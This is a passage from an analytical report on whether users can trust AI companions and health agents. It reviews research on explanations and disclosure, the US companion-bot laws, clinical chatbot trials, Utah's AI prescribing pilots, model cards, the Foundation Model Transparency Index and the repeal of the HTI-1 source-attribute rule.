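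Participants thought they were testing a site before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards, so they had little to lose. Some may have noticed the kidney clause and taken it for a joke. But people also seem to ignore terms outside the laboratory. The 2022 paper cites a study by Bakos and colleagues of more than 48,000 visitors to software sellers' websites, in which fewer than 0.2% opened the terms.

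Skipping a policy can be sensible, because most of it consists of promises that a dishonest company could make just as easily. But a company has little reason to make a false admission, such as that it sells transcripts, so a reader with only two minutes should look for what the company reserves the right to do. Putting the text directly on the page can also help readers. In an experiment by Steinfeld, also cited in the 2022 paper, almost 80% of people given only a link to a policy ignored it, while those shown a 451-word statement on the page itself spent close to a minute on it.

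### Explanations, full and empty

Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust alongside principles of AI ethics, and 108 of them connected trust with transparency or explainability. Many researchers assumed that people will trust an AI system more if its makers are open about it and explain it. Where the papers had evidence, it did not make clear when this happens.

The same explanation affects satisfied and disappointed users differently. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec studied 103 students in an online course who graded one another's essays and received grades that an algorithm had adjusted for harsh or lenient graders. One group saw only the adjusted grade, a second also read a paragraph about the adjustment, and a third saw the grade, the paragraph, the raw grades and how the algorithm had changed them. Kizilcec then measured the students' trust in the grading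 on a scale from 0 to 6.

| What learners saw | Trust when the grade was about as expected | Trust when the grade was lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, explanation and raw grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

The explanation brought disappointed learners' trust level with that of the others, but the gap returned when raw grades were added. The extra figures may have confused people or reminded them of the marks they had lost. Kizilcec concludes that designers should aim for moderate transparency. That may be good advice for keeping customers, but the study did not test whether the disappointed learners had been graded accurately. If the algorithm had treated them unfairly, restoring their trust did them a disservice. The groups were also small, and the results come from a questionnaire.

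An explanation may persuade people even if it tells them nothing. In a well-known experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, someone asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. When the request was small, 60% agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if the person said they were in a rush, and 93% if the reason was only "because I have to make copies." When the request was larger, the empty reason worked no better than none.

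*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea with a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw explanations that mentioned calories and body mass. The other ten saw empty explanations, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Two of the people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw full ones. Nobody who saw no explanations chose the recommended salad for lunch, but four people in each of the other groups did.

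The sample was too small to settle much, and everyone in it had a background in computing. More importantly, the app was a mock-up with no algorithm behind it. Even the full explanations described calculations that never took place, so participants' trust in the app could not have been based on how well it calculated.

Later results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes research in which empty explanations raised trust when people thought a human had written them but not when they thought a machine had. In Spillner, Ringe and colleagues' *My, my, how can I resist you?*, people guessed whether songs had won the Eurovision Song Contest, and bogus explanations made them less inclined to follow the AI. So a company can't count on empty explanations to increase trust.

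Good explanations can also raise trust without improving understanding. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested visual, rule-based and verbal explanations on 213 people, and all three raised scores on a standard trust questionnaire by similar amounts. People rated the system as more competent and more familiar, but their ratings of their own understanding and of its developers' intentions did not rise. Their scores for general willingness to trust machines also rose, although that is supposed to be a fairly stable trait, so the questionnaire may partly have measured a passing good mood.

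### Measuring whether trust is warranted

Most of these experiments measure how much people trust a system, but a user needs to know whether her trust would fall if the system were worse. A few studies come closer to testing this. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) varied the quality of both the system and the explanation, using classifiers that were right about 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. None of the explanations raised trust in any classifier, and nonsensical ones lowered trust in the 76% classifier. It is encouraging that explanations didn't raise trust even in the worst classifier, but participants could see its mistakes, whereas companion users can't see a company selling transcripts.

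Other results are less reassuring. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans, regardless of the accuracy they had seen. *Trust Me on This* (2026) showed people two answers to the same question from AI systems that look up documents before replying. One answer was objectively better, but people did not always trust it more. Patients comparing answers from two health agents face the same task, with more at stake.

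Average trust is the wrong thing to measure, as a calculation shows. Suppose half of all companions keep their contract, and a user who accepts a companion gains 1 if it keeps its contract and loses 3 if it doesn't. The acceptance rates below are invented.

| Disclosure | Users who accept a companion that keeps the contract | Users who accept one that breaks it | Average acceptance | Average result per user |
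|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | −0.5 |
| Reassuring explanation | 80% | 80% | 80% | −0.8 |
| Report that users can check | 75% | 25% | 50% | 0 |

If a study measured average trust, the reassuring explanation would score highest, even though it leaves users worse off than no disclosure. The report would appear to have no effect, but it removes users' entire loss. Even with the report, users only do as well as they would by refusing every companion, so they would need a report that distinguishes better between companions to come out ahead.

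An experiment could test whether people confide only in companions that keep secrets, without putting real secrets at risk. Researchers would give each participant a code worth $12 as long as nobody else learned it, and a companion that could earn her $3 more if she told it the code. Half of the companions would secretly pass the code to another player, who would collect the $12. A participant who shared her code would therefore gain $3 if the companion kept it secret and lose $9 if it didn't. Everyone would know in advance that some companions leak.

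Other participants would play the makers, writing their own disclosures and earning money for each user they attracted. The makers of leaky companions would therefore have a reason to imitate the discreet ones. The researchers would randomly assign some makers to publish nothing, some to publish whatever they liked, and some to let an inspector look at the system first. They would record who confided before anyone learned of a leak. The main result would be how much each kind of disclosure widens the gap between the share of users who confide in discreet companions and the share who confide in leaky ones. Losing $12 is much less serious than losing a marriage. One session also can't reproduce a year's attachment, so a longer version should let people get used to the same companion for several weeks.

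### The notice that a companion is an AI

US companion laws already rely on a disclosure that nearly anyone can understand. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve states with such laws at the start of September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) reported nearly 100 state chatbot bills that August, so more laws may follow.

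All twelve laws require providers to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI. New York requires this notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours in a long one, while California's general rule applies only where a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human. Several states have stricter rules for children. Washington goes furthest and requires providers to stop their chatbots from claiming to be human to any user. Providers must also detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer users to help, and some states make them publish how they do this.

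The notice corrects only the mistaken belief that a person is typing the replies. A child or a confused patient might well believe this, but an adult who has paid for an AI companion probably already knows she is talking to an AI. Careful and careless companies have to post the same notice, so she can't use it to tell them apart. Nor can she learn from it whether the company sells her chats, keeps notes she has asked it to delete, or steers her towards a more expensive plan. The notice could even mislead her about privacy. She might confess more freely because no human is replying, although the company's staff may be able to read everything she writes.

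Most of the laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect, but some experiments have tested similar labels. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies in which more than 6,000 people received sympathetic messages written by AI. People found the messages more empathic and supportive when they were labeled as written by a human. A truthful notice may therefore make a companion less comforting. That is a real loss for lonely users but hardly a reason to deceive them, since many people would want to know whether anyone actually cared.

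*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which people and organisations that admitted using AI in their work were trusted less than those that kept quiet. The paper attributes this to a sense that using AI was not quite legitimate. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use, but a person who expects never to be found out still does better by saying nothing. A disclosure rule that binds everyone at least stops honest firms from losing customers to silent ones. The loss of trust may be much smaller for AI companions, because users already know the companion is an AI and don't feel cheated when told.

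Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, advises legislators not to rely on warning labels to teach users about harms. The advice is also sound for identity notices, though they serve a different purpose. The duty to respond to suicidal users could save a user's life even if that user has never read a notice.

### Checking on the user's behalf

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that legislators like to require disclosure because it seems to cost little and leaves people free to choose, but that it works only if everyone involved does a difficult job well. Legislators have to pick the right facts, companies have to present them clearly, and ordinary people have to read, understand and use them. A statement short enough to read leaves out things that matter. Each new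 disclosure also competes for attention with all the others, which legislators overlook when they consider one law at a time. Most people facing an unfamiliar choice want advice rather than data. A disclosure rule can also take the place of one that would have protected them directly.

Disclosure can protect even people who never read it, provided that somebody else does. A journalist who finds a clause about selling transcripts can warn many users. A published promise also gives regulators something to enforce. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against BetterHelp, an online counselling service, for sharing customers' health information with advertisers such as Facebook after promising to keep it private. The company had to pay $7.8 million, and customers benefited whether or not they had read the promise.

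This reply depends on there being readers with the skill and time to look. *Transparent to whom* (2018) argues that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, and ordinary shoppers are unlikely to provide one. Bakos and his colleagues concluded that the minority who read terms carefully was too small to force companies to offer fair terms to everyone, as economists had once hoped it would.

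Experts can also be fooled, especially if the company chooses what they see. *How do I fool you?* (2019) showed 41 domain experts different explanations of a single model that used race and gender, features the experts considered unacceptable. Explanations that left out those two features led experts to trust a model they would otherwise have rejected. An expert who reads only the maker's explanation of a health agent might make the same mistake, so anyone checking the agent needs access to the system itself.

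When a user relies on others to check a company's promises, how much the absence of bad news should reassure her depends on how likely they were to catch and publicise a breach. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.6 probability that a companion's maker will keep its promise not to sell her chats. If there is a 60% chance that someone would have caught and publicised a breach by now, and false alarms never happen, a year without bad news has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.4, or 2.5, and her probability should rise to about 0.79. If the app is obscure and the chance is only 2%, the ratio is about 1.02 and her probability should barely change, even if all the app's code is public.

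## Accepting a system for its results without seeing inside it

A patient who can't understand any explanation of how her health agent works could judge it only by whether the people it treats get better. This approach draws on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right, even if the believer can't explain the process. If that standard is enough for intimate AI, makers could keep much of their technology secret without users losing anything.

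### The argument from medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for decades, although its mechanism remains uncertain. The reliabilist argument extends this practice to AI:

1. A doctor may reasonably prescribe a drug whose mechanism nobody understands, provided that trials show that it works.
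2. Researchers can test an AI system in the same way, by comparing patients who use it with patients who don't.
3. If the system does well, a patient may therefore reasonably accept it, even if nobody can see how it reaches its decisions.

Judging a treatment by whether its mechanism sounds plausible can also mislead patients, as two cases from medical history show. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that they were wrong. In another case, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because those people developed lung cancer and died more often than people who took neither.

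Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version of the argument that they call computational reliabilism. In their example, a program that nobody can follow calculates chemotherapy doses, and hospital staff are justified in believing its results because a reliable process produced them. Evidence of reliability can come from comparing the results with known answers and experimental data, from checking that they aren't an artefact of how the designers built the model, from the program's record of successes and failures, and from expert judgment.

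The paper also criticizes the usual alternative, which is to have a second program explain the first. Such a program might draw a heat map over a photograph of a mole to show which parts affected the diagnosis. But a doctor needs a reason to think the map is accurate, and the program that drew it may be just as hard to follow. This is a good objection to heat maps, but it doesn't apply to publishing server code, which a programmer can check without understanding the model. Durán and Jongsma say in their summary that their account does not require transparency, but they later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

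Looking inside a model can also reveal a fault that its accuracy score doesn't show. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than its rivals but rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other people. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. The prediction was correct, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home could have killed people. A reliabilist can rightly reply that the researchers should have tested the decision to send patients home, not the prediction, but a trial of that decision might have killed patients, while reading the model took very little effort.

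Someone who has a reliable result must still decide what to do about it. If an algorithm correctly warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of infection, one doctor may give antibiotics at once and another may wait for symptoms to spare the baby the side effects. Durán and Jongsma use this case to argue that a doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm without being justified in acting on it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of their arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, including this difference between justified belief and justified action. The problem is greater for a health agent that deals with patients directly, because there may be no doctor to ask whether a patient would rather live longer or have less pain.

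### Two trials with members of the public

Researchers have begun to run the kind of trial needed to justify accepting a system for its results. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues recruited 210 American adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College, for four weeks, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, average scores on a standard 27-point questionnaire had fallen after four weeks by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points.

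These differences are large, and measuring them didn't require understanding the model. But people on a waiting list know they aren't getting treatment, so some of the benefit may have come from attention or hope. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial tested a supervised chatbot. A company that released the same model without the staff would be selling an untested product.

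Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use any source. Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. These people chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, compared with 56.3% for the models alone.

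The participants weren't ill, and the models date from 2024, so current systems may do much better. Still, the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% is a serious reason not to treat a model's test score like the result of a drug trial. A chatbot's benefit depends on what patients tell it and how they interpret its answers. An agent that explains itself well might therefore help more people than a slightly more accurate one that doesn't, but only a trial with real users could show whether it does.

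### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A trial of a pill is evidence about every later pill made to the same recipe. A health agent has many parts, and its maker can replace any of them without the patient noticing. Even if nothing changes after testing, she needs to know how the version on her phone relates to the one in the trial. So accepting an agent for its results still requires its maker to disclose one fact about its insides, namely which version produced those results.

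The patients also have to be similar to those the system was tested on. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer center and a Copenhagen hospital. A widely used model for predicting sepsis also did worse at an outside hospital than its developer had reported. Drugs have this problem too, but they act on bodies, which differ less between hospitals than record-keeping does.

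A trial can detect only the harms its researchers look for while it lasts. A four-week trial can show whether a user feels less depressed, but not whether she stops seeing her friends over the following year. If a health agent wrongly tells a patient not to worry about a lump, she may still be very satisfied with the agent when the trial ends.

Finally, makers often choose which results to publish. Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). As with audits, a figure like that means little unless the reader knows how many tests the company ran. If doctors would agree with only 90% of an agent's recommendations in the long run, a maker that tests it on ten batches of 50 cases has about a 69% chance of getting at least one batch with 96% agreement or more. Registering a trial in advance, with its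 size and measure of success, prevents makers from publishing only their best results, provided that somebody checks that the results appear.

### The rule of three

Even an honest, well-designed trial may be too small to detect rare harms. Suppose that each patient has the same probability p of coming to serious harm, independently of the others. The probability that n patients all escape is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

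(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, a clean record would have been less than 5% likely. The true rate may be far lower than this bound. A patient can compare the bound with the highest failure rate she would accept, which is B/(B + L) for a benefit B and a loss L. The last column of the table shows the largest loss that each upper bound allows when B is 1.

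| Patients without a serious failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Largest loss worth risking for a benefit of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 32 |
| 500 | 0.6% | About 166 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 100,000 |

Five hundred cases without harm are enough to accept a cream that might cause a rash, but not an agent whose mistakes might kill. That many cases will usually expose a bad system, but they do little to distinguish a fairly safe system from a very safe one. A system that harms 1 patient in 10,000 has about a 95% chance of a clean record over 500 patients, while one that harms 1 in 100 has less than a 1% chance. A clean record therefore favors the safer system by a likelihood ratio of about 145. A system that harms 1 in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of a clean record, so the ratio between the 1-in-10,000 system and this one is only about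 1.6.

The bound also applies to the average failure rate across everyone in the trial. If 50 of the 500 patients have dark skin and the system reads photographs of dark skin badly, the bound for those patients must be calculated from 50 cases, which raises it to about 6%. A single failure among the 500 would raise the overall bound from 0.6% to about 0.95%.

### A rash and a leak

A rash caused by a skin cream is an easy harm to count. The patient sees it, a doctor can examine it, and if it fades when she stops using the cream, they have a fair idea of the cause. When a user's transcript is sold, there is no visible sign of harm. Years later, an employer may turn the user down without giving a reason. A randomized trial wouldn't detect the harm, because people whose secrets had leaked would give the same answers to a questionnaire as everyone else.

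Suppose 500 users of an AI companion report no leak, but a user could trace only 1 leak in 100 back to the company. The rule of three puts the rate of traced leaks at no more than about 0.6%, so the rate of actual leaks could be as high as about 60%. Even that limit is too low, because the rule assumes that users' risks are independent. A company that sells transcripts will probably sell them in bulk, so 500 users may provide little more evidence than one.

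Testers can detect some leaks, for example by giving a companion an email address that they use nowhere else and waiting to see who writes to it. If advertisements for debt relief arrive a week after a made-up confession about gambling, the testers have found something that they couldn't have learned from a satisfaction survey. But they can't detect an employee who reads the chats for amusement, or a buyer who never contacts the user, so the aspirin argument doesn't apply to confidentiality.

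### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In a staged rollout that began in Utah in October 2026, Nolla Health, a New York company, lets an AI system issue initial prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the one-year pilot is open only to adults and excludes severe acne and oral drugs. The system has to choose from treatments approved in advance. These limits make the pilot much safer, whatever the model is like, because they cap the harm a bad choice can do.

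ABC News (2026), in *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah*, quotes the company's description of three stages. In the first, which covers 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month and every case that involves a side effect or that the system escalates. ASCO AI in Oncology describes more frequent checks, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

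While physicians approve every prescription, a clean safety record is evidence about the AI and the physicians together. If the AI chose a dangerous cream and a physician stopped it, no adverse event would follow. The rate at which physicians agree with the AI is better evidence about the AI itself, but 100 patients are too few to estimate it precisely. If physicians disagreed with 5 of 100 prescriptions, the upper bound on the true rate of disagreement would still be about 10%. Physicians who see the AI's choice before making their own may also be inclined to agree with it. Even when they agree, the treatment may not clear the patient's skin, because physicians and the AI can make the same mistake.

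The middle stage is a better test of the AI alone. If it covers 500 patients and none has a serious adverse event, the upper bound on the rate of such events is 0.6%. If the 500 include the first 100, only 400 patients count, and the bound is 0.75%. That seems low enough for creams with a long safety record, but the stage may last only eight weeks, and a skin cancer that the system mistook for a pimple might take longer to become apparent.

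Once sampling begins, reviewers will still hear about harms that patients notice and report. They may miss mistakes that patients don't notice, such as a prescription for a useless cream that a patient keeps paying for. If the AI makes three such mistakes in a month, a 10% sample has about a 27% chance of including at least one. To show by sampling alone that these mistakes occur in no more than 1 in 100,000 prescriptions, physicians would have to review about 300,000 cases and find none. At a 10% sampling rate, that would require 3 million prescriptions in a state of about 3.5 million people.

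None of the three stages includes a comparison group, so the pilot can't show whether patients do better than they would with a dermatologist or a supermarket cream. The pilot also isn't equivalent to a drug approval. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether the system is a medical device that needs review by the US Food and Drug Administration.

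The stages also don't show what happens to the photographs of patients' faces. For that, patients depend on the company's agreement with the state, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). It bars Nolla from selling user data and allows transfers only for listed purposes, such as filling prescriptions or obeying a court order. It also forbids terms of service that disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs. This gives the company a reason to prescribe carefully, but it may not cover a leaked photograph, which is not obviously an output. The state also says the agreement is not an endorsement.

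Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic applies a similar schedule to prescription renewals for chronic conditions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's commentary, reports that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then about 10% at random. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among those 250, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous renewals in that class would be 1.2%, twice the bound for 500 acne patients. Because these drugs can do more harm than an acne cream, the schedule would need many more cases to justify the same confidence in a heart drug. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, called the state's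 approach "a flawed regulatory playbook".

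## Model cards and other reports written by the developer

A patient who wants to judge a health agent by its results usually has to get them from the company that sells it. The company may publish them in a model card, in a longer technical report or inside a hospital's records software. In each case, the company ran the tests, chose which results to report and wrote the text. Such a report can be honest and useful, but its value as evidence depends on which questions the developer had to answer and what consequences it would face for a false answer.

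### From two pages to system cards

Model cards were partly a response to face recognition software that worked badly for some people. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial systems couldn't detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that computer vision systems had higher error rates for groups such as darker-skinned women. Any documentation that came with such models contained little that would have warned a buyer. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers attach a one- or two-page record to every model they release.

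A model card has nine sections. For a model that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs, the first sections would give the developer, version and date, and explain what the model is for and what it is not for, such as photographs of children. Later sections would list factors that might affect its accuracy, including skin type and camera type, and explain how the developer measured success and which photographs it used for training and testing. The card would end with the results, ethical concerns and any remaining warnings.

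Mitchell and colleagues mainly want developers to report results separately for different groups. Suppose the skin model is right about 97% of light-skinned patients and 77% of dark-skinned ones, and a tenth of the test patients have dark skin. Its overall accuracy is 95%, which could reassure dark-skinned patients even though the model is much less accurate for them. Mitchell and colleagues also want results for combinations of groups. They cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges saw that the company hired many women and many Black people, and concluded that it couldn't have discriminated against Black women. But the women it hired were white secretaries, and the Black people were men in the factories. A health agent could likewise do well on average with women and with older patients, but badly with older women.

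The model card proposal makes allowance for developers who can't describe their training data, and it doesn't require them to reveal trade secrets. None of the nine sections covers what happens to the photographs that patients send in. Jacovi and Miller matched the European requirements for trustworthy AI with the available kinds of document, and they singled out model cards only for accuracy. They matched privacy with documents about datasets, which cover the data that developers use for training and testing but not what a user confesses to a companion already in use.

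Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people harmed by a model could use its card to seek a remedy. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. Some evidence suggests that practitioners respond to cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model.

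The large AI laboratories now publish much longer reports on their main models, often called system cards. Most of the added material covers tests of what the model can do and what risks it poses. A small company that rents such a model to build a companion may publish nothing of its own and refer customers to the laboratory's card, which was written before the companion existed.

### What a developer's tests leave out

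A developer chooses which tests to run on its own model. A companion maker might report how often its model offers a crisis line to users who state outright that they want to die, but never test how the model responds to users who only hint at it over three weeks. A parent worried about those hints would learn little from the model card, even if every number in it were correct.

A model may also have been trained on the test questions, because developers use enormous collections of text that can include published tests. Suppose a health agent gets 70% of unfamiliar questions right, but 40% of the test questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 82%. Readers can work out the 70% figure from the score only if they know the size of the overlap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that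 none of the 13 developers studied adequately disclosed this overlap. Developers often revealed little about their methods and gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and only some let outside evaluators test a model before its release.

The product may also behave differently from the model described in the card, because the app's instructions and stored notes affect its replies and a filter may block some of them. To save money, a company may run a quantized version of the model, which stores each weight less precisely and can answer some questions differently. These differences can make the product safer or more dangerous than the card suggests. The British chatbot experiment showed that a model's score can also differ greatly from its users' results.

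Finally, a card describes one version of a model, which the company may since have replaced. Mitchell and colleagues included a version field so that readers could match known faults to the right model, but someone using an AI companion may never see a version number. A public change log would help if it also covered changes to the instructions and the memory.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

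Wan and colleagues' Index scores how much the developers of large general-purpose models disclose. For the third edition, published in December 2025, the team contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use after release. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, seven companies submitted reports about themselves and the researchers prepared reports on the other six. AI agents helped search for public information, and the researchers manually checked everything the agents found.

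The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that these two companies shared no information about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them.

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Part of the rise and the later fall comes from changes in method. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies they had never scored before, so the averages for 2024 and 2025 are not directly comparable. There is also evidence of a real decline. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's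 by 14 and Anthropic's by 5, though the totals don't show how much of each fall was due to the new indicators.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed much more than those that sell to consumers. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four business-focused companies averaged around five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing the resources behind their models. A likely reason is that a bank or a hospital has staff who ask for documents before signing a contract, while a person choosing an AI companion does not. The five large companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. If so, a middling score is poor evidence that a company is careful, since careless companies have the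 same reason to aim for one.

Several indicators bear on what the user of an AI companion counts on:

| What the user counts on | What the Index asks the developer to disclose | What a full answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "My chats won't train the next model" | The five largest sources of user data in training, and how users learn of this | Smaller sources |
| "Deleted chats are gone" | The policy on keeping and deleting data | Whether staff and backups follow it |
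| "It isn't steering me towards the premium plan" | The default instructions in at least one product | The instructions in the user's own app |
| "It will still be the same companion next month" | A log of changes and a policy on versions | Changes that another company makes to the app |
| "I'd hear about a leak" | Major security incidents | Leaks that nobody noticed |

None of the 100 indicators directly covers whether a company sells conversations or which employees can read them. A total score can also hide the result that matters most to a particular user, such as someone who cares mainly about data deletion. Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI and satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI did, but one of those two concerned the policy on keeping and deleting data.

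The Index measures whether a developer has disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is true. A company earns the same point for disclosing that it keeps every chat forever as for disclosing that it deletes them overnight, even if it ignores the policy. This is a reasonable way to measure transparency, but the score is not a safety rating. Asking the chatbot is not a reliable way to fill the gaps, because it may have no information about how the company stores data.

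### Source attributes in American hospitals

Hospitals are a better place than the consumer market to test whether anyone uses developers' reports, because hospitals employ people to choose software. More than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use federally certified software, according to Healthcare Business Today's *Navigating The HTI-1 Final Rule*. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs the certification program. In January 2024 it finalized a rule, known as HTI-1, that in effect required certified software to include a model card for predictive tools, such as an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

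From January 2025, developers had to make 31 "source attributes" of each such tool available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule and its repeal, lists some of them, including the tool's developer and funder, its intended patients, its known risks, the data behind it, its performance and the developer's plans for monitoring it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the description had to be in plain language and available on the screen or through a link. Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools.

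ONC estimated that hospitals with better information would choose more sensitive sepsis models, which could save up to $3 billion over ten years. ONC assumed that the developers' figures would be accurate at other hospitals too. But at least one widely used sepsis model had already performed worse at an outside hospital than its developer reported. A rule that only requires developers to publish their own figures will pass such errors on to buyers.

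In December 2025 ONC proposed to abolish the source attributes (Federal Register, 2025). Software developers had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use them, and had complained that other technology companies selling similar tools were exempt from the rules. ONC had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one, or that any hospital had removed a bad algorithm because of them. It concluded that its assumption about their value had been wrong. ONC also wanted to comply with a presidential order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

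The evidence on clinicians is plausible, although it came from the companies that had to pay to comply with the rule. A nurse on a night shift is unlikely to study a tool's training data while its alarm is ringing. But we can infer little from this about hospital committees, which might read the attributes once, before buying a tool, and leave no public record of it. If their use of the attributes had a 10% chance of leaving a public record in the first year, finding no record would be 90% as likely if they used the attributes as if they didn't, which is hardly any evidence against the rule. ONC's stronger point is that it had promised measurable benefits and nobody had measured any. To find out whether people read a disclosure, a regulator should require developers to count how often users open it.

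According to Nonalgorithmic, most of the public comments on this part of the proposal opposed it, and some pointed out that the attributes' real readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. ONC retreated on other parts of its plan. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* had proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria, but the final rule removes only 14, according to Vaidya (2026), *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The final rule, issued in October 2026, still abolishes the source attributes and the duty to manage risks, both of which end on December 28, 2026.

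ONC argues that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal rule against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic replies that many of these tools fall outside the agency's review of medical devices, and advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again after every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a rural clinic with only one available vendor may not be able to, and is also less likely to have anyone who can test the tool. The disclosure rule never protected patients using a health agent on their own phones, because it covered only tools supplied with certified records software.

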